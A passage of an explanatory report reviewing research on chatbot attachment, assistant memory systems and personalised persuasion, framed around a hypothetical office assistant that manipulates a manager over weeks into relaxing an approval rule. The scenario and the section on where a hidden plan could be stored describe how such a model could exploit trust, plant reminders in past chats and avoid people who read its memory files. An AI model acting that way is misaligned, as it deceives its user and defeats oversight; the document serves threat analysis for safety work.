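Kirk and colleagues used a **steering vector** to set how strongly the model sought a relationship. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers, called activations, which the next layer works on. A steering vector *v* is a fixed list of the same length that researchers add to the activations *a* at one layer. The next layer then receives *a* + λ*v*, where the multiplier λ sets the strength. To find *v*, the researchers used about 16,000 pairs of replies, in which one reply sought a relationship and the other avoided it. They adjusted the vector until adding it made relationship-seeking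 replies more likely and subtracting it made relationship-avoiding replies more likely. Each participant then talked to a version with λ fixed at −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1.

Written instructions could have produced similar behaviour, but users can get a model to abandon its instructions. When simulated users demanded a different style midway through a chat, models that relied on instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, while the steered model shifted by less than a quarter of a point.

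However, the vector made the model more sycophantic (more likely to tell users what they want to hear) as well as warmer. Its score on sycophancy tests rose from 37 to 89 per cent as λ went from −1.5 to 1.5, a slightly wider range than in the trials. People who became attached to the warmer versions may therefore have been responding partly to a model that agreed with them.

The researchers also assigned topics and memory at random. Half of the participants discussed personal matters such as health, careers and relationships, while the others debated UK policy with a model that argued for the proposal. Half talked to a version that had summaries of their earlier conversations, and the rest talked to one that started afresh each day.

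### People liked the warm model less but missed it more

After the first conversation, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the difference was 4 points, because people tired of the relationship-seeking versions and gradually found the others more engaging.

Attachment changed differently over the trial. Every Friday, participants rated their separation distress, meaning how sad they felt that the week's conversations were over. Their ratings were 6.0 points higher with relationship-seeking versions of the model. The next table gives other differences, averaged over the trial or measured at its end.

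| Rating, from 0 to 100 | Relationship-seeking compared with relationship-avoiding | Personal topics compared with policy |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 | No clear difference |
| Helpful | No clear difference | −4.3 |
| Feeling understood and connected | +10.3 | +3.5 |
| Reliance on the model | +2.7 | +8.6 |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 | +6.7 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship | +5.8 | +7.5 |
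| Seeing the model as a friend, not a tool | +14.5 | +5.7 |

A warm manner did the most to make people feel close to the model, but personal topics did more to make them rely on it and confide in it. Over the four weeks, the effect of topic on reliance grew from 7.2 to 10.1 points, and its effect on self-disclosure more than doubled. This is partly because a debate about housing policy gives people little reason to mention their own problems. Still, the results suggest that the office assistant might gain more from letting the manager talk about last year's outage than from being charming.

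Separation distress rose by about 1.9 points a week across all versions of the model, and slightly faster with the relationship-seeking ones. Most of the increase came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access to the model. Their sense of being understood and connected fell by 1.7 points a week.

To check these self-reports against behaviour, Kirk and colleagues told participants at the end that the servers would shut down. Participants could leave at once or stay, for no extra pay, to say goodbye to the model, and 44 per cent said goodbye. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high as in the one-session trial, which implies a rate of a little under 30 per cent there. Some participants were probably just being polite. The comparison is also weaker than the others because the researchers did not randomly assign people to one session or a month of sessions.

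Research on addiction distinguishes liking an experience from wanting to continue it. Kirk and colleagues used separation distress to measure wanting, and classified participants by whether their liking and wanting had risen or fallen over the month. Twenty-three per cent wanted the model more while liking it less, which the researchers treat as an early signal of dependency. This group included people who had talked to the coldest versions, so warmth does not explain every case. Relationship-seeking versions produced about one more such case per 23 people than relationship-avoiding ones. Conversations with a warm model about personal topics produced one more per 11 people than conversations with a cold model about policy.

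Another 45 per cent or so of participants both liked and wanted the model more as the month went on. This group matters at least as much for manipulation, since they would presumably keep coming back too. In total, about two thirds of participants wanted the model more, although the jump in the final week must have inflated this share.

After a month of conversations, participants who had talked to relationship-seeking versions also scored 4.9 points higher on questions about whether AI systems are really conscious and have feelings, though most people still thought that AI was not conscious. A single session had no measurable effect on these beliefs. A person who believes that an assistant can suffer might be more open to a request made for its sake, but the researchers do not report testing this.

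Despite this attachment, relationship-seeking versions made no measurable difference to loneliness, anxiety, depression or general wellbeing after four weeks, though they improved people's mood right after a conversation.

### Too much warmth backfired

Engagement, attachment, seeing the model as a friend and wanting AI companionship in the future all peaked at λ = 0.5 and were lower with the warmest version, at λ = 1. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel around robots that look almost human. Participants may have been put off when a machine displayed strong emotions or claimed to have had life experiences.

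A misaligned model would therefore build attachment more effectively by being moderately friendly than by gushing. This makes detection harder, because many companies also want their assistants to be moderately friendly. The researchers used another language model to score 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 on relationship-seeking. The median 2025 model scored about the same as their own model at λ = 0.28, more than halfway to the most effective dose they tested.

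The level of warmth that produces the most attachment on average may not be the most effective for a particular person. In the trials, each participant used a model whose warmth stayed fixed for the whole month, whereas a capable manipulator could start formally and become friendlier only with people who seemed to welcome it. The trials therefore don't show how much attachment a model could produce if it adjusted its manner to each user.

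### Memory made little difference to attachment

In the memory condition, GPT-4o summarised each conversation, recording facts about the participant, their preferences and emotions, the advice they had received and anything the steered model had claimed about itself. The steered model received these summaries before the next conversation, with instructions to use them. When asked whether the AI seemed to remember earlier conversations, participants gave an average rating of 83.6 out of 100 with memory and 33.0 without it.

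But memory did not make the model more likeable, engaging or helpful. It moved participants 3.0 points towards seeing the model as a friend and 4.5 points towards feeling that AI seems conscious, but most of its other effects were too small to detect. Kirk and colleagues suggest that warmth creates an illusion of being remembered. Even when the model had no memory, participants rated relationship-seeking versions 13.2 points higher for remembering them.

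This result is a reason to doubt that removing memory would prevent attachment, but it is much weaker evidence that memory doesn't matter for manipulation. A model can use notes on a person's refusal to improve its next proposal without the person feeling any closer to it. The trial used summaries only to make the next conversation more personal.

### Longer use of ChatGPT and Replika

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab that asked people to use ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, non-personal topics or a free choice of topic. The analysis covers 981 people.

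Participants who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended the month lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, and they socialised less. But they chose how long to talk, so people who were becoming lonely may have talked more. The study also had no comparison group without a chatbot. Dependence averaged only 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5 after the first week, and most people used ChatGPT for barely longer than the required five minutes.

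The random assignments produced small differences. Among people who spent the same time on ChatGPT, those with the expressive voice were less dependent than those who typed, and those assigned personal topics were slightly less dependent than those who chose their own. The second result seems to conflict with the Oxford trial, perhaps because the two projects measured different things. Fang and colleagues asked about distress at separation and a felt need for the chatbot, while Kirk and colleagues' measure of reliance covered wanting to discuss problems with the model and acting on its advice. Comparing people with equal usage is also questionable, because the voices made people talk for longer.

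Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, analysed the same 981 people, so their findings are not a second, independent trial. They looked at whom participants would choose to talk to about personal issues. The share who would choose AI rose from 25.4 to 31.9 per cent over the month, while the share who would choose a human fell from 82.1 to 76.5 per cent. (People could choose both.)

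| Assigned topic | Would choose AI before the trial (%) | Would choose AI after it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6 | 43.2 |
| Free choice | 24.9 | 34.4 |
| Non-personal | 20.2 | 19.0 |

The non-personal group partly substitutes for the missing control group, since its members also used ChatGPT daily but did not change their preference. However, the groups already differed before the trial. The researchers also excluded more than half of the 2,539 people who enrolled, mostly for missed tasks or surveys, which can undo some of the benefit of random assignment.

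Shi and colleagues also ran two shorter experiments, in which people spent five minutes discussing an emotional experience with either an AI or a human stranger. Afterwards, 70.1 per cent of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose AI next time, compared with 45.5 per cent of those who had talked to a human. The shift towards AI occurred even among people who had originally asked for a human. A preference for confiding in AI can therefore begin with one conversation, although participants stated this preference right after talking.

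This preference could help a manipulator by reducing how often the target hears another view. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes a related three-week trial, in which participants talked every other day to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or to none. If the effect in its title carries over to the office, a manager who takes her worries to a flattering assistant may find it harder and less satisfying to talk to her colleagues. She might then never mention the daily list to the one colleague who would have objected to it. After a month, however, about three quarters of the ChatGPT participants would still choose a human for personal issues.

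In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a companionship app, or, as a control, playing *New York Times* word games. Among the 155 people who finished, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or the effect on their relationships. Four weeks later, 22 per cent of the Replika group said they had kept using the app after the trial, while 62 per cent of the word-game group said they had kept playing.

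With fewer than 80 people in each group, this trial could easily have missed effects as small as those in the larger trials. Popular daily puzzles are also a hard comparison to beat. But the follow-up, unlike the four-week trials, measured whether people came back without being paid. Most people stopped using a product made for companionship, so a manipulator who depended on their return would have lost them. A work assistant has an advantage because the manager needs it for her job, whether or not she enjoys talking to it.

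### Attachment is not compliance

Attachment gives a manipulative model three of the requirements for a long campaign: repeated access, information for a user model, and a relationship. An attached person returns to the model, tells it about themselves and perhaps consults other people less. In the Oxford trial, participants' comfort in sharing personal thoughts averaged 68 out of 100 across all versions, so people might tell even a cold model a good deal about themselves.

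But none of these models had a continuing aim that people's trust or dependence could serve. Llama's steering vector made it seek closeness, but not in order to get something else. The researchers did not instruct ChatGPT or Replika to obtain a permission or a concession. The trials therefore show what regular contact can do to people, but not whether a model could plan that contact and then exploit it.

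They also leave open whether attachment would make people agree to a request. Someone may enjoy an assistant's company, miss it at weekends and still refuse to let it bypass a safety check. The manager might also approve a request from an assistant she finds dull because its figures have always been right. *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025), a talk on the UK AI Security Institute's research, treats relationship-seeking, persuasion and deception as separate capabilities.

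Single-session experiments have had mixed results. In *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, 2026), an assistant argued against expert recommendations in a fictional scenario with 407 participants. A warm tone and replies fitted to the user's context each made the assistant less persuasive, and the version with neither persuaded people most. People who trusted the assistant more were more likely to follow it, but the effect of warmth did not come from increased trust. By contrast, *The Bots of Persuasion* (2026) found that each additional point of perceived closeness to a chatbot was associated with a €1.00 larger donation. This is only a correlation, and generous people may feel closer to a chatbot that asks them to give.

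Kirk and colleagues may already have better evidence. Every week, their participants also discussed moral dilemmas with the AI, and whether to donate part of a £5 bonus to charity. The researchers have reserved these results for a separate paper. The results could show whether people who became more attached also gave more. Because the task was repeated weekly, they might also help show whether the effects of repeated persuasion accumulate.

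Even those results might not apply to the manager, whose trust rests more on the assistant's competence than on affection for it. The Oxford trial's weekly survey included seven questions about attachment, but none was about this kind of trust. Fang and colleagues did ask about trust and found that people who trusted the model more were also more emotionally dependent on it, but they asked only at the end of the month, so they could not tell whether trust had grown. To find out how trust in an assistant's work develops, researchers would have to give people real tasks, let the assistant do them well for several weeks, and track how often people still check the results.

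## What do deployed assistants remember from one conversation to the next?

The assistant in the office example built its successful proposal around something the manager had mentioned a month earlier. A language model by itself cannot carry such a detail from one chat to the next. Training fixes its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, and an ordinary conversation does not change them. The model generates each reply from its prompt, which is all the text it receives at that moment. An assistant therefore remembers someone only if software saves text about them and later adds it to a prompt.

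### Notes, summaries, searches and files

The simplest method is a list of notes, which ChatGPT has had since April 2024. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the model wrote these notes during a chat, usually only after a strong cue, such as a request to remember a trip to Singapore in July. It carried nothing else into later chats, and many of the notes went out of date.

Summaries require less from the user. In April 2025, OpenAI added a background process it calls dreaming, which reads many past chats and summarizes what seems useful about the person. This picks up remarks that nobody asked ChatGPT to remember. The 2026 version relies mainly on dreaming, although some users can still switch back to the list of notes.

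An assistant can also search old conversations. In an early version of Claude's memory, every chat began blank, and Claude had one tool for searching past conversations and another for fetching recent ones. The blogger Simon Willison confirmed this by asking Claude to list its tools. A search returns the person's own words, so it avoids the errors that a summary can introduce. However, the model will search only if something in the current chat suggests that an earlier one is relevant.

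Finally, an assistant that carries out tasks can keep files. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), Gemini saves text files and code on a remote computer while it works on a task, and these may contain sensitive information from the user's email or other connected apps. Claude's current memory also consists of short files on different topics, which Claude updates as it chats, according to Anthropic's announcement *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*.

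### One worry, a month later

Suppose that in March the manager asks for help with a budget and adds that she is afraid of losing her job when the company reorganises in April. A month later she opens a new chat and asks the assistant to draft a memo about the approval rule. The way the product stores memories determines whether the model has access to what she said about her fear.

Suppose an assistant's memory is a list of notes, and in March the model wrote that a user was worried about losing her job in the April reorganisation. When she later asks for a memo, the software places that note in the prompt with her request, and the model can word the memo to suit someone who feels insecure. If the model did not write the note in March, it has no record of her worry.

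A background summary might mention her worry about losing her job in the reorganisation, in a paragraph about her work, and revise it as time passes. In OpenAI's example, a note that the user is going to Singapore in July becomes a note that they went. This kind of update can be wrong even for a trip, since the user may have cancelled it, and it works less well for a fear. By May the reorganisation is over, but the date doesn't show whether she kept her job. Unless she mentions the outcome in a later chat, the system has to leave the note out of date or record a guess.

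If an assistant relies on search alone, the prompt at first contains only her request. A search for "approval rule" would probably miss a conversation about a budget, so the worry might never reach the model. Products that combine methods have fewer such gaps, but they are still selective. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* says that ChatGPT searches a person's history for context only when that is likely to help.

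An assistant that keeps task files might have recorded her worry in its instructions for writing her memos. It would then read about that worry every time it wrote a memo, even if the new request had nothing to do with it.

Company rules also affect what an assistant remembers. By default, Claude does not store information about health, ethnicity, religious beliefs, politics and similar subjects, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. It does store professional context and details about the people in a user's life. Claude would probably store the manager's fear for her job, but not a remark that the fear was making her ill, unless she had allowed sensitive topics. Her fear for her job would probably be more useful than the remark to an assistant trying to get a rule relaxed. Gemini has a looser rule, since Google warns that Gemini may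 use sensitive information from chats when memory is on.

### Memory in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini

The companies' help pages and announcements describe the following arrangements in late 2026.

| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it draws on | A regularly updated summary of past chats, saved notes, and in some cases files and connected apps such as Gmail | Short files by topic; on paid plans, also search over past chats | Insights from past chats, saved instructions, task files, and connected apps if the user allows them |
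| On by default? | Varies by plan and region; the newest version is off in healthcare and regulated workspaces | On for individual accounts, off for company accounts; sensitive topics off for everyone | Past chats on by default in at least some countries; connected apps off |
| Can users read it? | Yes, as a summary that may leave details out | Yes, topic by topic | Yes, as a summary |
| Can users delete it? | Yes, but a saved note can outlast the chat it came from | Yes, but a topic file can outlast the chat it came from | Yes, by editing the summary and deleting the chats behind it |

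When Google brought Gemini's past-chats setting to Canada, it turned the setting on for everyone, and Android Central's *Gemini keeps asking me to turn on Personal Intelligence* also describes it as on unless users opt out. In the EU and the UK, however, Google cites user consent as its legal basis for memory.

Anthropic leaves memory off by default for company accounts, so in the office example the manager's employer would have to turn it on before Claude could build up a picture of her over six weeks. The account's owners could not open her memories in the product, but they could export them along with her conversations. The system does not log her edits to these memories, so an investigator who exported them in week six might not be able to tell what she had changed or removed.

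Connected apps let an assistant learn things the person never told it. If the manager had connected her email to ChatGPT or Gemini, either could find the message in which her superiors blamed her for last year's outage, even if she had never mentioned it.

Users may have to delete information in more than one place to make an assistant forget it. To remove a saved memory completely, a ChatGPT user has to delete the memory, the chat in which they first mentioned the information, and any copy in a file or connected app. The option "Don't mention this again" only makes ChatGPT less likely to bring the subject up, and the original source remains. For Gemini, Google tells users to delete the relevant chats and also disconnect the app that holds the information, because Gemini could still use whichever source remains. Someone who regrets confiding in an assistant could easily believe that the information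 is gone when the assistant can still use it.

### How well ChatGPT recalls and updates facts

OpenAI judges memory by whether ChatGPT carries facts forward, follows preferences and accounts for the passage of time. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* reports the company's results.

| OpenAI's measure | 2025 (%) | 2026 (%) |
|---|---|---|
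| Factual recall | 67.9 | 82.8 |
| Following preferences | 55.3 | 71.3 |
| Long-term accuracy | 52.2 | 75.1 |

"Long-term accuracy" seems to correspond to the test of keeping up with time, in which the right answer depends on what has changed since the person mentioned something. This was ChatGPT's weakest result of the three in 2025 and has improved the most, although ChatGPT still fails about a quarter of these tests. OpenAI wrote the tests and graded its own product, so the size of the improvement is less certain than its direction. The tests did not cover Claude or Gemini.

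These error rates would matter in a long campaign. Suppose the assistant must recall three separate facts about the manager, and each recall succeeds independently at OpenAI's rate. All three would succeed about 31 per cent of the time at the 2025 rate and about 57 per cent at the 2026 rate. Forgetting a fact need not end the campaign, because the assistant could ask her again and few people would find it suspicious when software forgets something. A confident mistake might do more damage. If the assistant consoled her about a job she had not lost, she would learn that it kept notes on her fears and that the notes were wrong.

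The tests may also measure the wrong kind of recall for this purpose. In OpenAI's example, a user asks what to buy for "my photography setup", and the model can tell from these words that it needs a stored fact. The manager will not ask for a proposal that takes account of her fear of blame, so the assistant has to recognize without a cue that a remark about an outage is relevant to a request about approvals. A model could score well on cued questions and still be poor at making such connections, or it could be good at making them but score badly because it forgot mostly trivial details.

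### Memory changes the advice people get

OpenAI published pairs of answers to the same question, one with memory and one without, to show how much a person's history can alter a recommendation. Asked to plan a few free days in Singapore, ChatGPT without memory suggested a food market for an easy first dinner and the resort island of Sentosa for a beach day. With memory, it advised against Sentosa unless the user specifically wanted a resort. It also recommended restaurants that take reservations, because the user disliked cramped seating when alone.

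The answers to the photography question differed more. Without memory, ChatGPT gave the user a long checklist and left them to work out which parts were compatible. With memory, it named one flash trigger to buy. OpenAI chose these examples to advertise the feature, so they don't show how often memory improves an answer, only that it can turn a list of options into a single recommendation. This saves the user work, but it also leaves them with fewer alternatives to compare, which would make it easier for an assistant to steer them toward a particular option.

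Following someone's preferences can also turn into agreeing with them too readily. OpenAI wants memory to respect instructions such as "don't bring up Stan again". Suppose the manager says in March that she is tired of hearing about audit risks. An assistant that still avoids the subject in April is following her preference but giving her worse advice about the approval rule. A test that rewards a model for following preferences would count this as a success.

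A tester could find out whether memory itself makes a model more agreeable by asking it the same questions with and without a person's stored history, in cases where the person is wrong, and counting how often it corrects them. The Oxford trial also compared versions with and without memory, but the results described above concern people's feelings towards the model, not how readily it agrees with them. More agreement could both help and hinder a manipulative model. The manager might enjoy the assistant's answers more, but a model that gives way to her stored preferences would also be more likely to drop the exemption for good once she had refused it.

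### Who starts the conversation

Memory is more useful to a manipulator that can choose when to use it. ChatGPT and Gemini can both send people messages based on past chats, within limits. ChatGPT used to do this through Pulse, which did research overnight and presented it in the morning. In 2026, OpenAI announced that scheduled tasks would replace Pulse (*ChatGPT Pulse*). A user can now ask for a daily briefing based on their past chats and emails. According to The Decoder, scheduled tasks run at most once an hour and pause when the user becomes inactive. ChatGPT therefore could not use them to keep messaging someone who had stopped using it.

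Gemini has a similar feature called Daily Brief. It is a morning list of tasks and priorities drawn from Gmail, Google Calendar and past chats, followed by suggested next steps towards the person's long-term goals (9to5Google, *Gemini app makes Daily Brief free in the US*).

The schedule determines when these messages arrive, but the model has a lot of influence over their content. An assistant that sends a daily briefing could not choose to write to the manager on the afternoon after a successful audit, but it could put the approval backlog at the top of her list the next morning, which would probably work almost as well.

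### Where could a hidden plan be stored?

All of these features store information about the user, such as her job, habits and worries. The campaign in the office example also required a stored aim, but memory products have no private place to keep one. If Claude wrote in a topic file that it intended to get the approval rule relaxed, the manager could read the file in her settings, and her employer could find it in an export. Google collects some of the steps in Gemini's reasoning, and human reviewers read a sample of chats. A plan written in plain words could therefore be discovered at any time, but only if somebody looked.

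But the assistant would not have to write the plan down. It could keep notes that the manager prefers one daily list to separate approvals, that she is busy until the auditors leave, and that she likes to have written procedures to point to. These notes are all true and would also help an honest assistant. A model already aiming to get the rule relaxed could use them in week six to work out the thirty-day trial from scratch. Because the notes would preserve only facts about the manager, the model would have to form the same aim again in every session, which it may not do reliably.

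An assistant could also hide reminders for itself in past chats, because they contain its own words as well as the user's. After the manager refuses the exemption, the assistant might reply that the two of them can look at small changes again once the audit is over. She would read this as politeness, but if the assistant found the sentence through search in a later session, it would have a reminder of what to propose and when.

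The assistant has less control where a background process writes the summary. That process might record that the manager is preparing for an audit but leave out that she refused an exemption because of it, and the assistant would lose the detail it most needed. In ChatGPT, the summary users can read may omit things that still influence its answers. OpenAI also warns that the list of sources below a response may not show every factor that shaped it. A manager who checked the summary and the sources and found nothing odd would have some reassurance, but less than a Claude user who can read every topic file.

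Someone who reads the notes will therefore probably catch a careless plan but miss a careful one. Resetting the memory and deleting the old chats is more effective because it removes what the assistant knows about the person, whatever the assistant's aim, although earlier concessions such as the daily list would remain.

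## Does knowing a person better make a model more persuasive?

Stored facts about a person help a manipulator only if it can use them to make better choices. In the office example, the assistant had to infer that the manager feared blame, predict that she would accept a change she could defend on paper, and choose its proposal accordingly. Current models infer some kinds of personal information well. The evidence is more mixed on how well they predict reactions and tailor messages, and in most of the experiments the model had very little information about the person.

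### Inferring traits and beliefs

Models can infer facts that people never state. According to *Beyond PII* (2025), they can estimate someone's location, age, income and sex from text, and a mention of a distinctive landmark may be enough to identify a city. Removing names and other identifiers does not prevent this, although *Evaluating Personal Information Output from Conversational Interactions in Generative AI Systems* (2026) notes that accuracy varies by attribute. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) reports that models have also inferred depression, stress and suicidal thoughts from people's writing. Leakage of personal information through such inferences can accumulate over repeated interactions, according to *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026).

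Personality is harder to infer. Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025), in *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, gave three models 555 interviews about recent emotional and social experiences, and compared the models' estimates with the speakers' own answers to a personality questionnaire. They concluded that models still have limited ability to infer personality from natural language. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) describes an earlier system that drew on more than three million job interview transcripts. Its estimates had an average correlation of only 0.37 with people's traits, which accounts for about 14 per cent of the variation between people. A fear of blame is more like a personality trait than an age or a home town, so the assistant's guess about the manager could easily have been wrong.

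Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, show how such guesses go wrong. They had Llama-3.3-70B list lasting facts about chatbot users and asked human annotators to check them. The annotators found problems with an additional 22 per cent of the facts when the conversations came from real users instead of the artificial ones in existing benchmarks. Over-generalisation accounted for 53.9 per cent of the doubtful cases. For instance, the model inferred that someone was learning French because they had once asked for a translation. It also inferred from a fictional cover letter that the user had five years of marketing experience.

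Many of these errors are fixable. When a small classifier flagged unsupported facts and the model revised them, the annotators' acceptance rate rose from 58 per cent to over 90 per cent in a sample of 250. In a long campaign, the assistant can also check its guesses against how the manager behaves. One remark about an outage is weak evidence for the guess about blame, but her refusal just before the auditors arrive makes it more plausible.

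### Predicting how someone will react

A detailed interview can allow a model to predict accurately what a person will say. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* cites a project in which researchers interviewed 1,052 people for two hours each and built a model-based agent to imitate each of them. The agents reproduced their subjects' answers with 85 per cent accuracy. Manipulation requires a different kind of prediction, though, because the manipulator has to foresee how the person will respond to its actions.

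Whether knowing a person better makes a model more persuasive depends on **theory of mind**, the ability to reason about what others believe and want. Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, tested this ability by asking models to give simulated characters particular beliefs through actions alone. For example, to make a character wrongly believe that a clock is in the cupboard, a model could let him see it there, send him out of the room and then move it. GPT-5 completed about 80 per cent of the tasks and was the only one of six models to outperform the human participants. However, its results varied more between settings, such as a hospital and a hotel, than the humans' results did, and every model was worse at producing false beliefs than true ones.

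An assistant that compiles the manager's daily list could similarly influence her beliefs by leaving off a failed change. But the manager might ask about the missing item, whereas the simulated characters only watched what happened around them.

Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, tested whether a model would find out what it needed to know to persuade a target. The persuader and the target play a game in which they discuss three policy proposals, each of which affects three things, such as the safety of language models and the speed of their development. The persuader knows all nine effects, but the target knows only five. Learning two particular facts would lead the target to choose the persuader's proposal, but learning all the facts would lead it to choose a different one. The persuader therefore has to learn what the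 target knows and values, and then disclose some facts and withhold others.

In half the conditions, the persuader could see the target's knowledge and values from the start. The target was a rational computer program, a person acting on assigned values, or a person acting on their own values. The table shows how often the target chose the persuader's proposal.

| Target | Persuader | Knowledge and values hidden (%) | Knowledge and values shown (%) |
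|---|---|---|---|
| Rational program | Humans | 29 | 22 |
| Rational program | OpenAI's o3 | 6 | 65 |
| Person with assigned values | Humans | 34 | 35 |
| Person with assigned values | OpenAI's o3 | 51 | 66 |
| Person with their own values | Humans | 37 | 54 |
| Person with their own values | OpenAI's o3 | 43 | 94 |

When o3 had to discover the program's views for itself, it did no better than chance. It asked fewer questions than the human persuaders and disclosed about twice as many facts, which made it more likely to reveal one that favoured a rival proposal. Moore and colleagues suggest that o3 lacks a causal understanding of other minds. They allow for other explanations, including poor planning and a poor fit with a program that never volunteers information.

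People were easier to persuade than the program because they volunteered information and responded to arguments that it ignored. When targets had their own values and those values were hidden, o3 asked an average of only 0.6 questions per game but still succeeded 43 per cent of the time. A model can therefore persuade people without understanding them well.

The rise from 43 to 94 per cent suggests that understanding them would still help a lot. But the higher figure comes from only 18 games, and the difference is no longer statistically significant when the researchers relax their rules for excluding games. The researchers also used a version of o3 from April 2025, and newer models may ask better questions.

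An assistant with memory could learn a person's worries even if it fails to ask about them. Over six weeks, the manager will mention many of hers without prompting, and an assistant that stores them will start later conversations with much of the information that the game's persuader could see on the screen.

### Why studies of tailored messages disagree

Researchers disagree about how much more persuasive a model becomes when it tailors its message to a person. Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, had ChatGPT write messages to match recipients' psychological profiles. In four studies with 1,788 participants, these messages had significantly more influence than non-personalised ones.

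*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, published in 2025, is another common source for the claim that tailoring works. Its 900 participants debated a human or GPT-4, and some of their opponents received sociodemographic data about them. GPT-4 with these data raised the odds of greater agreement by 81.2 per cent compared with human opponents who didn't have them. The effect of tailoring, however, is the difference between GPT-4 with and without the data. In September 2026, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues reported in *Author Correction* that a calculation error had made this difference look statistically significant. They now estimate that the data increased the odds by 48.7 per cent, but the plausible range runs from a decrease of 2.9 per cent to an increase of 127.6 per cent, so the experiment is compatible with a large benefit from tailoring or with none.

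Other experiments found little or no benefit from tailoring messages to the reader. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, GPT-4's political messages were persuasive, but tailoring them to the reader's demographic attributes did not make them more persuasive, however many attributes the model used. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) also found that customised messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. In the Levers experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated the average gain from tailoring at 0.43 points on a 100-point scale.

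Akbulut and colleagues attribute some of this conflict to researchers using "personalisation" to mean different things. The models in these studies did receive very different information.

| Study | What the model knew about the person | What the person received | Gain from tailoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matz and colleagues | Psychological profile | A written message | Significant |
| Salvi and colleagues | Sociodemographic data | A live debate | Uncertain |
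| *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* | Demographic attributes | A written message | None found |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Opinion on the issue and written reasons for it; in some versions also nine demographic and political facts | A live conversation | 0.43 points |

Demographic data are a weak guide to what would persuade an individual. Knowing that someone is 45 and has a degree does not tell you whether she cares more about cost or fairness. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) agree that their null result for demographic tailoring does not show that personalisation fails in general, and they suggest that the result may be a lower bound on the effect of personalisation.

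This explanation doesn't account for the Levers result, because there the model also had information on what participants thought about the issue and why. The gain may have been small because the untailored model also received people's objections during the conversation. The subject may also matter. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* raises the possibility that the best argument for a policy is much the same for everyone.

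Some positive results may also reflect how researchers measured success. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, people rated political advertisements as more persuasive when the text matched their openness to new experiences, but those ratings don't show that the advertisements changed anyone's mind. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites experiments in which an agent's emotional language and apparent personality affected trust and empathy without consistently affecting donations.

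Getting the person wrong can make an appeal less persuasive. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), personalised appeals raised more money than generic ones in only one of two studies, and appeals personalised for the wrong kind of person consistently did worse than both. A model also has to identify when personal information is relevant. Zhang and colleagues found that models treated 20 to 40 per cent more facts as relevant to a request than people did. People judged the personalised replies no better than generic ones in 54.6 per cent of cases, although models used as judges usually preferred the personalised replies.

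Few studies have directly tested whether knowing a person better makes a model more persuasive. Only one of the studies reviewed in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) explicitly used personalisation.

### Simulated clients with detailed profiles

Simulations let researchers give a model much more information about its target. In *Ψ-Bench* (Han, Du and colleagues, 2026), one model plays a client with a detailed profile, and the model under test tries to win a debate, improve the client's outlook, or get the client to do something, such as drive a friend to the airport. Another model scores the persuasive effect from 1 to 9. Of the ten models tested, GPT-5.1 had the highest average score, 5.79.

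In six-turn debates, stronger models kept improving after weaker ones levelled off. But the models' scores for adapting to the client stopped rising before their scores for persuasive effect did, so the later gains may have come more from additional arguments than from a better understanding of the client.

When the models could read the client's full profile and had instructions to plan with it, their persuasive effect rose by an average of 18.24 per cent. For two models, Han and colleagues also tried the profile of a very different person and a profile that a specially trained model had inferred from the conversation. These are the scores for DeepSeek-v3.2:

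| Profile given to the persuader | Debate | Counselling | Everyday request |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.81 | 5.25 | 3.34 |
| A very different person's | 5.17 | 5.44 | 3.08 |
| Inferred from the conversation | 5.70 | 5.64 | 3.82 |
| The client's own | 5.87 | 5.50 | 4.53 |

In debate and counselling, even the wrong profile helped, so knowledge of the person doesn't explain all of the improvement. Any profile may lead a model to reason more about its audience. For everyday requests, the wrong profile made the model less persuasive, while the right one produced the largest gain. The other model, Qwen3-8B, showed the same pattern for requests. Of the three scenarios, requests are the most relevant to the office, where the assistant is trying to get the manager to approve something.

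The inferred profiles improved persuasion even though they were not very accurate. On a similarity scale where a perfect profile scores 100, they scored about 50 to 52, compared with 43 to 48 for the wrong profiles. Han and colleagues conclude that relevant details matter more than a complete profile. The assistant might gain more from one correct guess about blame than from a long file on the manager's habits.

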